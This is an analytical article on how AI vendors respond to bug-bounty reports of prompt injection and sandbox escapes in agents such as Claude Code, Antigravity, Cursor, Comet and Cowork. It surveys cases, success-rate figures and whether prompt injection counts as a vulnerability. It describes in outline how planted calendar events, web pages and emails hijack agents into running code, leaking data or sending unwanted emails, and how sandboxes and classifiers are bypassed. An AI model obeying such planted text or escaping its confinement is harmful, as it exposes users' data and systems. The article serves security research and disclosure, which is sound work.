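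OpenAI created the new programme without conceding that prompt injection is a vulnerability. It already had a Security Bug Bounty, and the new programme covers problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Staff from the two programmes sort reports together and can move them between programmes. OpenAI might therefore pay a researcher for hijacking an agent and still classify the result as a safety issue. The announcement does not commit the company to issuing a patch or a CVE after it pays.

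Anthropic and Microsoft were already more welcoming of AI reports than OpenAI in 2025. Piao and colleagues listed both among nine vendors, including Google and Meta, that encouraged such reports and explained what they would accept. Anthropic wrote that it would "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude, and it had expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around its models. However, inviting reports of any safety concern is a weaker commitment than promising to treat a hijacked agent as a security flaw.

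Microsoft published a separate table of severity ratings for common flaws in AI systems. These ratings reflect how serious a flaw is and help determine what a researcher earns. Microsoft had also revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to refine its criteria and payouts. For adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker alters an input to confuse a model, it described the result as "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". The word "deterministic" sets a high standard, because a language model can respond differently to the same page on two visits in a row.

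### How often does an attack have to work?

OpenAI required the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Meta's rule was vaguer, excluding results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Either rule suits conventional software fairly well, since a given input will usually crash a program every time or not at all. The same attack on an agent can succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so its success rate is part of what describes it, and an attack with a low rate can still do harm.

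Take a hypothetical page that hijacks an agent on 8% of visits. A report about it would fail OpenAI's threshold by a wide margin. If agents visit the page 1,000 times, though, the attacker can expect

1,000 × 0.08 = 80

successful hijackings. Another page that works on half of all visits, but receives only 100 of them, would produce 50. The second attack is eligible for a reward and the first is not, although the first does more damage. Publishing a web page costs an attacker almost nothing, and neither do the 920 visits on which nothing happens.

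Repeated attempts on the same person also make success more likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.08, nine attempts have about a 53% chance. Real attempts may not be independent, since a user who notices something strange may stop the agent, and a vendor may block a page after the first complaint. But an agent that reads a hundred emails a day gives an attacker many chances to try.

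The threshold makes more sense given that the people checking reports need to see an attack work and later confirm that a change has stopped it. If an attack used to succeed half the time and the change had no effect, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing it fail five times in a row. For an attack that succeeded 8% of the time, it takes 36 consecutive failures to bring that chance down to 5%.

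Bounty staff are also short of time. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The freeze did not cover its AI programme, but it shows what can happen to a bounty when reports take much less effort to send than to check. Asking for an attack that works half the time quickly removes many doubtful claims.

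This is a good reason to have some threshold but a weaker one for setting it at 50%, because a company that sells agents can run one against a test page 36 times without a person watching. OpenAI's announcement also does not fix the number of trials, which affects who passes. In a test of ten runs, an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of tests, and the person who found it would go unpaid by chance. Google has described assessing both the impact and the probability of an AI flaw. A vendor that weighs the two together can take a rare attack seriously if it would give an attacker control of the whole computer.

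OpenAI's 50% threshold also isn't comparable to the attack success rates that vendors publish for their own products. The threshold applies to a single attack, whereas Anthropic's figure for its Chrome extension, for example, is an average over many. An agent could resist most attacks and still fall for one particular page on most visits.

### Antigravity's list of known issues

Most bounty programmes pay only for new information, so even a harmful and perfectly reliable attack earns nothing if the vendor already knows about it. Google (2023) included this rule in its first criteria for AI reports. The rule makes sense for a specific bug awaiting repair, since otherwise a hundred people could claim payment for the same discovery. It works differently when the known issue is a whole class of attack.

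Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, six weeks after announcing its AI bug-bounty programme, and researchers began reporting flaws the same week. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began listing known issues publicly only after receiving those reports. Google had licensed the underlying code from the makers of the Windsurf editor, and Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May.

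Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) quotes at length the two entries on the list. One described data theft through indirect prompt injection, and the other described what Google summarised as "Code execution through prompt injection". These are the two outcomes that users have most reason to fear. In October, Google had offered up to $15,000 for an injection that stole sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, but a researcher who did this to Antigravity's main agent in November could expect Google to reply with a link to the list.

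Mindgard, an AI security company, received that link three days after the launch. Google told it that "Only first reports of technical security vulnerabilities are in scope". Mindgard replied that its finding was not a prompt injection, and Google reopened the case. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data theft. The earlier text had mentioned only one route, through the preview of formatted text, while the new version referred to "multiple vectors" and ended its description of the leak with "or by other means". That wording sets no clear limit, so a researcher who finds a new route can't tell from the entry whether Google already knows about it.

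In *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, deadbits (2025) thought the entry Google cited differed slightly from the reported bug, but could understand a decision to treat every harmful indirect injection as one underlying risk. If the cause is that a model can't reliably separate instructions from information, Google may learn nothing new about that cause from another demonstration. But the demonstration can still reveal a missing control elsewhere in the product, such as a user confirmation before a tool runs, which Google could add without solving the problem in the model.

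Google was also unclear about whether it planned a fix. It closed Mindgard's report with the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", while Willison (2025) described the listed flaws as ones that Google was working to fix. The status may just have been the nearest option in Google's tracking system, but to a researcher it suggests that Google will leave the behaviour as it is, whereas calling a flaw "known" suggests that a repair may come.

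Google's list treated code execution as a known issue only when the setting for terminal commands was on "Auto", the recommended default, which leaves the decision to the agent, or "Turbo", which runs nearly everything. If users chose "Off" instead, the agent could run only commands they had approved in advance, and Google asked researchers to file a report if they got past that restriction.

The list also left out Antigravity's browser-use agent, the part of the product most like a computer-use agent. Both entries exclude it in the text that Mindgard reproduces, although Willison wrote that the known issues involved attacks through the browser agent. The list therefore did not rule out reports of hijacking the browser agent, though Google might still have refused them for another reason.

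The invitation to report failures of the "Off" setting remained open after the launch. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), a collection of bug reports published in March, quoted it to support a claim that planted text could make Antigravity run a program even in secure mode, Google's strictest setting for the agent. Google does seem willing to fix failures of secure mode. CyberScoop reports that the company patched another flaw that combined prompt injection with file creation to bypass it and run an attacker's code.

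## What happened when researchers reported code execution?

Vendors usually fixed flaws that let an attacker escape a sandbox or bypass a security mode, but they usually rejected reports in which the agent only used access its owner had given it. Both patterns had exceptions, and some vendors reversed their first answer.

Most of the public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve coding assistants, which write and run programs for software developers, rather than agents that look at a screen and click. Their makers' responses are still relevant because coding assistants, like computer-use agents, can run commands and be manipulated by planted text. The cases closest to a screen-operating agent involve Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, and Anthropic's Cowork.

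Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. They benefit when buyers worry about agents, which is a reason to be sceptical of their severity ratings. They also choose which cases to publish, so the cases may not be a representative sample. The dates they give are more reliable, because a vendor could easily contradict a wrong one.

### Access that the user had granted

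Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's desktop app to other programs, run outside any sandbox with all the user's privileges. In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX showed in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that an attacker's calendar entry could make Claude run the attacker's code. The user in the demonstration had connected Claude to Google Calendar and to a tool that runs commands, then asked it to check the latest events and "take care of it".

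Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described the extensions as a local development tool and said users choose which connections to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that a victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

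LayerX stressed that Claude had shown no confirmation prompt. Both accounts can be true, since the prompt would not appear if the user had switched it off. The two companies disagree about what that permission covered. LayerX thought Claude should get the user's informed consent at least once before passing calendar data to a program that can run code. Anthropic's advice to install tools carefully doesn't address this, because neither tool in the demonstration was malicious and the attacker only needed to be able to put an event in the calendar.

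Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, scored the flaw's severity himself, giving it 10 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale. That score is debatable, because a 10 requires that the attack need no action from the victim, and here the victim has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar.

Anthropic gave a similar answer about Skills, plug-ins that automate particular tasks in its coding assistant, Claude Code. Inga Cherny of Cato Networks, a network-security company, altered a copy of a Skill to run ransomware and reported this to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills," according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware*. The company also pointed out that Skills are meant to run code, and that users see a warning beforehand that Claude may use a Skill's contents,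 including its code.

This refusal is easier to defend than the one LayerX received, because Cherny's victim installs a malicious plug-in, much as people have always installed malicious programs. But Claude reviewed the code it could see before running the Skill and flagged nothing, which a user might reasonably take as a sign that the Skill was safe.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By the end of the month, Johann Rehberger, who had made Claude install a program in 2024, had shown that asking Claude Code to summarise a web page could lead it to run an attacker's program.

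Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times (60% to 80%), according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since four successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Even a 28% success rate would matter for a setting that people leave running unattended.

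Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, it called Auto Mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and said it was no security guarantee. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", arguing that nobody should expect a classifier to catch a determined attack built from steps that each look harmless, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access. The Next Web attributes the argument about the real boundary to Rehberger, who also recommends both precautions.

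Crosley defends Anthropic's answer as the correct way to think about Auto Mode, not a dodge. Simon Willison agrees with the practical advice to use a sandbox. But his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) also highlights that in a few of Rehberger's test runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, and Auto Mode blocked Claude's attempt.

Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attacker had set up the agent's environment so that an apparently sensible action ran the wrong code. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have had little to detect.

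### Two refusals that Cursor reversed

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. If a developer using Windows opened a project folder containing a malicious program, Cursor could run the program without asking. The flaw needed no prompt injection, or even an AI model. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported it on 15 December 2025.

An automated system then failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme, and a month passed before Cursor's security chief stepped in. On 16 January 2026 the programme closed the report as out of scope. It reopened the report the same day, after Mindgard objected and HackerOne, which hosts the programme, reproduced the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates several times over the following months but got none from Cursor, and it published full details on 14 July.

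In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor replied that it works under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content and tools to bring into their workspace, and Cursor gives them controls for managing what they trust. A spokesperson repeated this explanation in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Cursor also said that the flaw affected only Windows users whose folder already contained the malicious program, and that customers who expected to handle hostile projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that prevents such projects from running code automatically. It accepted blame for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

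Because Cursor's list includes prompts and outside content, the same reasoning would cover a prompt injection, but here Cursor applied it to a conventional bug with a conventional fix. In August it changed the program so that the planted file no longer runs, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Nothing in Cursor's description suggests that users lost a feature they wanted. The usual reason for accepting a risk, that the fix would sacrifice too much, is hard to apply to seven months of inaction on this flaw. Cursor's scope ruling determined whether Mindgard's report qualified for a reward, but Cursor fixed the flaw anyway.

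Cursor reversed another refusal much faster. On 19 February 2026, Cato reported two flaws that could let planted text run an attacker's commands outside Cursor's sandbox. According to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February because its threat model did not cover the misuse of connected services, even reputable ones. Three days later, Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April.

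Cursor's initial rejection of Cato's report is hard to reconcile with what it had already acknowledged. Ten days earlier, a CVE had appeared for another escape from its sandbox, fixed in version 2.5. *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the CVE's description, which names prompt injection as a way to carry out the attack. The rejection therefore looks more like the judgement of whoever first read Cato's report than a settled policy.

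The two flaws Cato reported also received CVEs, but late. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record for one of them, appeared on 25 June, 84 days after the fix. It classes the attack as needing no user action, which gives some support to how LayerX scored its own finding but doesn't make that score official.

### Paid without a public notice

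Security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, hijacked coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In each case, text posted on GitHub, the code-hosting site, could lead the agent to reveal credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them: Anthropic $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

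Anthropic's payment was small given how severe it rated the flaw. It received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also reach more sensitive credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic confirmed it could and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub at first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It paid in March 2026 but still classed the problem as a known architectural limitation.

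None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Anthropic revised the security considerations in its documentation, but a customer would have to reread that page to notice.

Guan's main complaint is that people using older versions may never learn that they are exposed. Organisations rely on scanners that compare installed versions with public vulnerability records. Many deliberately keep an automated tool at one version so that an update can't disrupt their work. If the vendor improves a later version without publishing a record, the scanner finds nothing wrong with the old one. A notice matters less when the vendor runs the whole product on its own servers, where one repair reaches every customer, but Guan's targets ran inside customers' own automated workflows.

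Vendors have some excuse for hesitating. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and any version that fixes the flaw, and these repairs were partial. Google added cautionary instructions to its agent's prompt, while Anthropic removed one of its agent's tools. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle if adapted, though he had not tried to defeat the change completely.

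But a CVE identifies a vulnerability whether or not anyone has fully fixed it, and customers need a warning more when the fix is partial. Prompt injection vulnerabilities can also receive CVEs. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists Rehberger's reports from August 2025, including CVE-2025-53773, which covers an attack on GitHub's own Copilot that began with planted text and ended in code execution.

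Anthropic also issued no security announcement or CVE when it fixed a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop the assistant from contacting unapproved sites. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*, the flaw existed from 20 October 2025 until 31 March 2026, when Anthropic released a repaired version. Guan reported the flaw three days after the release, so Anthropic had not delayed acting on his report. Still, users had relied for more than five months on a sandbox that an attacker could bypass, and Anthropic gave them no particular reason to update.

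SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* mentions that another hole in the same sandbox did get a CVE, so omitting CVEs was not a consistent policy. Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to lead its vulnerability disclosure work, and its disclosures may become more consistent.

### Broken sandboxes and security modes

Google's repair of Antigravity's Secure Mode is the clearest example of a vendor fixing a control that an injection had defeated. Pillar Security, which sells protection for developers' computers, found that planted text could make Antigravity run an attacker's code even with its strictest settings on. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) dates the report to 7 January 2026, although CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* gives 6 January. Google accepted the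 report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March.

Pillar's initial report demonstrated the attack with direct injection, which Google's bounty rules exclude. Google accepted the report anyway, probably because Secure Mode should have stopped the code from running regardless of who supplied the text. Even in this case, Pillar's timeline includes no CVE or advisory, the public notice that would normally accompany a fix.

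In July, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described seven more ways Pillar had got commands out of coding assistants' sandboxes or past their restrictions. Vendors had already fixed five. Three of those affected only Cursor, one affected OpenAI's Codex, and one affected Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenAI also paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Three of the five had public advisories by then, one of them with a CVE, and the other two were still waiting for a CVE.

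The remaining two flaws were in Antigravity. Google classed both as valid security vulnerabilities and praised the quality of the research, but lowered their rating because it thought them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick a developer or rely on the developer trusting a malicious project, according to Google's reasoning as reported in Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the technology site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

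Pillar responds that developers face this risk every day, because much of their work involves other people's projects. Google's decision is also surprising because one of the two attacks bypassed Secure Mode, which Google had repaired in February after Pillar's earlier report.

### Browsers and desktop agents

Comet's agent could open files on the user's computer, as the user could by typing an address into the browser. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* showed that a calendar invitation could lead the agent to read these files and send them to an attacker. The attack stole data rather than executing code, but the dispute might have gone the same way. Zenity acknowledged that Comet was operating "within its intended capabilities", so Perplexity could have answered that users had chosen a browser whose agent can open files.

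Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, submitted its report to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity treated it as critical. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026, but Zenity found a way around it within four days. After a second fix, Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the attack no longer worked, 114 days after its report. Perplexity had changed the browser's code so that the agent cannot open local files no matter what the model decides, though users still can. It also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions.

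Zenity reported a related attack that could steal passwords or take over an account with the password manager 1Password. 1Password placed the root cause in Perplexity's browser, and Perplexity addressed it before the findings became public. In the announcement, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Vendors could cite his first sentence to justify refusing a fix, but Perplexity made one without anyone settling whether the problem was a bug.

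Brave, which makes a rival browser, disclosed an earlier Comet vulnerability in August 2025, and Perplexity's head of communications replied, "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave later reported further injection attacks against Comet and other AI browsers.

Anthropic's responses to reports about Cowork were more mixed. In July 2026 the security company Armadin described how an attacker could take full control inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its limits on network access. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Makers of ordinary software often argue the same, because someone who can already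 run programs on a computer can usually do most of the damage without the extra flaw. The disclosure still raised the concern that security teams can't easily see what happens inside the simulated computers Cowork creates on office workers' machines.

Later that month, other researchers showed that Cowork could escape its confinement on a Mac and reach the user's files. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that Anthropic partially mitigated the problem.

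The newest case concerns Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to the Claude app on their computer. On 4 November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even from a different machine. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, which will remove this route. Weizman, whose employer sells security products, argues that other Claude features have the same underlying design.

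### Does a broken promise predict a fix?

One explanation for these outcomes is that vendors fix the problem when a reported attack defeats a control they promised, and reject the report when the attack only uses access the user granted. In the table, which tests this explanation, a sandbox, security mode or similar restriction counts as a promised control if the vendor offers it as protection.

| Case | Did the attack defeat a promised control? | Outcome | Does the explanation fit? |
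|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Skills | No | Refused | Yes |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | No | Refused | Yes |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | Disputed | Refused | Only if Auto Mode promised no protection |
| Cursor, malicious program in a folder | No | Refused, fixed after publication | No |
| Cursor, Cato's two sandbox flaws | Yes | Refused, then fixed with CVEs | Yes, after escalation |
| Guan's attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents | Partly | Paid and partly mitigated, no CVE | Unclear |
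| Guan's attack on GitHub's agent | Yes, filters and a firewall | Paid, but called an architectural limitation | No |
| Claude Code's network sandbox | Yes | Fixed, no CVE | Yes |
| Antigravity, January report | Yes | Fixed and paid | Yes |
| Pillar's five flaws in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Yes | Fixed | Yes |
| Pillar's two later flaws in Antigravity | Yes | Accepted, downgraded, reportedly not patched | No |
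| Comet, theft of local files | Not clearly | Fixed | No |
| Cowork on Windows | Yes, by an attacker already on the computer | Refused | No |
| Cowork on a Mac | Yes | Partly mitigated | Partly |
| Claude Dispatch | Unclear | Product being retired | No test |

The explanation fits sandboxed coding assistants best. It does not fit Comet or Mindgard's report, where the vendors eventually fixed flaws that had not clearly broken a promise. It also does not fit GitHub's agent, Antigravity's two later flaws or Cowork on Windows, where a control failed and the vendor did not treat the failure as decisive.

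Willison suggested a different explanation in 2025, after reading Rehberger's month of reports. Several vendors had left flaws open beyond the usual 90 or 120 days, and Willison thought that in most of these cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful. That fits Comet, because Perplexity could block the agent without affecting users who open files themselves. It also fits the flaw Mindgard reported, which Cursor could fix without making its editor less useful. LayerX, by contrast, was asking Anthropic to restrict how Claude combines tools, and much of the reason people install the extensions is to combine tools.

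The two explanations overlap, because a vendor can usually repair a broken sandbox without removing a feature. Neither explains Cursor's seven-month delay or Google's decision on Antigravity. Pressure also seems to matter, since Cursor fixed one flaw only after Mindgard published it and took up two others after Cato escalated them past the first reviewer.

If vendors mainly fix flaws that break their promises, the users who were promised the least get the least protection. An attacker who hijacked Claude during computer use in Cowork would not have to escape a sandbox, and Anthropic could truthfully say it had told the user there was none.

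Auto Mode raises a further difficulty because the vendor also decides which of its controls count as guarantees. Anthropic had grounds for saying that it never guaranteed Auto Mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a week before the change took effect, said that the feature "does not eliminate risk" and disclosed that the classifier had missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks even after improvements. Its main claim was that Auto Mode was at least as safe as permission prompts as people actually use them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) had also argued in May that human approval is fallible and that the engineering task is to cap the damage an agent can do.

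Other statements encouraged much more confidence. The August announcement reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts had succeeded against three Claude models in Auto Mode. An outside company ran that test with attacks tuned against an older Claude model, whereas Rehberger built his attack for the product itself. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, recalls that Anthropic's Cat Wu told an audience the month before the announcement that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison adds that Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

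The announcement recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but it did not advise them to isolate Claude Code or say that Anthropic regarded isolation as the real boundary. Anthropic kept Auto Mode after Rehberger's report, and on 22 October it announced that the setting would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It explained that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked".

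## Can prompt injection be fixed, and does that decide whether it is a vulnerability?

Vendors have often defended a refusal by pointing out that prompt injection has no complete fix. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 for keeping problems with a model's security out of its bounty, and GitHub called a successful attack on its agent an architectural limitation. Such statements suggest an argument in four steps:

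1. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
2. So no patch can remove prompt injection as a class.
3. A weakness that nobody can patch is a property of the technology, not a vulnerability.
4. So a vendor has done enough if it warns users and makes attacks less likely.

There is good evidence that models mix up instructions and data, but that doesn't mean every product built on such a model must be equally exposed. There is even less reason to conclude that a flaw nobody can patch is not a vulnerability.

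### Why models mix up instructions and data

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a text field, such as a website's search box, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text as a command.

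A language model has no such separation. It reads the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can use labels and training to add a distinction between the two, but the technology itself has none. David C concludes that it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

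Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, gave much the same diagnosis at a conference in June 2026, as reported in Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). OpenAI agrees, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because leaving a problem unsolved is easier to excuse if it can't be solved. But the NCSC, which doesn't sell agents, reached the same view two weeks earlier.

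None of them calls a solution impossible. They describe current language models, and someone may still build a model that keeps instructions and data apart.

### Three things a fix could do

People who argue about whether prompt injection can be fixed often mean different things by "fixed". A fix could eliminate the whole class of attack, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection in a program that uses them throughout. It could reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Or it could limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent, as Perplexity did when it stopped Comet's agent from opening local files. A vendor that cannot eliminate prompt injection can still make attacks succeed less often and limit the damage they do.

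OpenAI's December post is mostly about lowering the rate. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an automated attacker. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. It learned to steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

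In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its automated attacker and released it to all Atlas users. It called this a "security update" and wrote of finding and patching exploits. OpenAI therefore uses the usual terms for fixing software when it describes particular attacks, although it expects prompt injection as a class to remain.

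Training a model on more attacks does not always protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two attack tools on the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the tools had found a few tricks and kept rewording them, so the larger collection contained more rewordings but few new tricks.

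This was a small test on a small model, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They also built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. Standard attacks succeeded an average of less than 0.5% of the time against models trained with this system. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

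### How often attacks on computer use succeed

Anthropic publishes detailed attack success rates in its system cards, its reports on the abilities and risks of new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers 14 computer-use scenarios. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each, 2,800 in all. The table shows the results for models that reason at length before acting.

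| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93%, 5 of 14 |

The extra safeguards check what the agent reads for signs of an injection. They made no difference for Fable 5.1, against which only two attacks succeeded. That is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.26%.

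These rates are low even though the test favoured the attacker in some ways. Gray Swan had optimised the attacker on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. Progress has been fast. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

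Computer use was still the most vulnerable setting in another test that Anthropic reports. Gray Swan assembled 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios from its public competitions, such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 during computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other work with tools. Across all the scenarios, the chance was 1.0%. It was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. A vendor that cites Claude's rates as evidence that the problem is under control may be selling an agent that is much easier to hijack.

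A success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its coding attacker, using more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios as the old one. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 56.87% of the time, compared with 9.26% for the old attacker. With the extra safeguards, the rate was 12.80%, compared with 2.05%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and not a forecast of what real attackers will achieve, but plans to make it the main coding test. Anthropic gives no result for an equally strong attacker on computer use, so the 0.07% rate applies only to the particular attacker tested.

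All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests had diverted about 64% of the requests to that model. The attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is a good result for Fable 5.1, but customers are exposed to whichever model answers, so the filter increased their risk from prompt injection here.

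The choice of test matters as much. In one browser test, Anthropic found that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The technology news site The Decoder, citing another Anthropic result, put the same model's failure rate on targeted attacks at more than 30%. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem in browsers. In Gray Swan's test at that time, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results and changed some of the conditions.

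Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, so that an agent resists 995 attempts in every 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

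1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. The attacker would have an even chance after only 139 attempts. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, 1,000 independent attempts give a chance of about 50%, and it takes roughly 7,200 to reach 99.3%. Cutting the rate to a seventh therefore makes an attacker try about seven times as often. That may deter someone who has to break into a website to plant each injection, but it will hardly trouble someone sending emails. As Anthropic points out, an attacker need not pick a victim at all and can send one message to a thousand inboxes.

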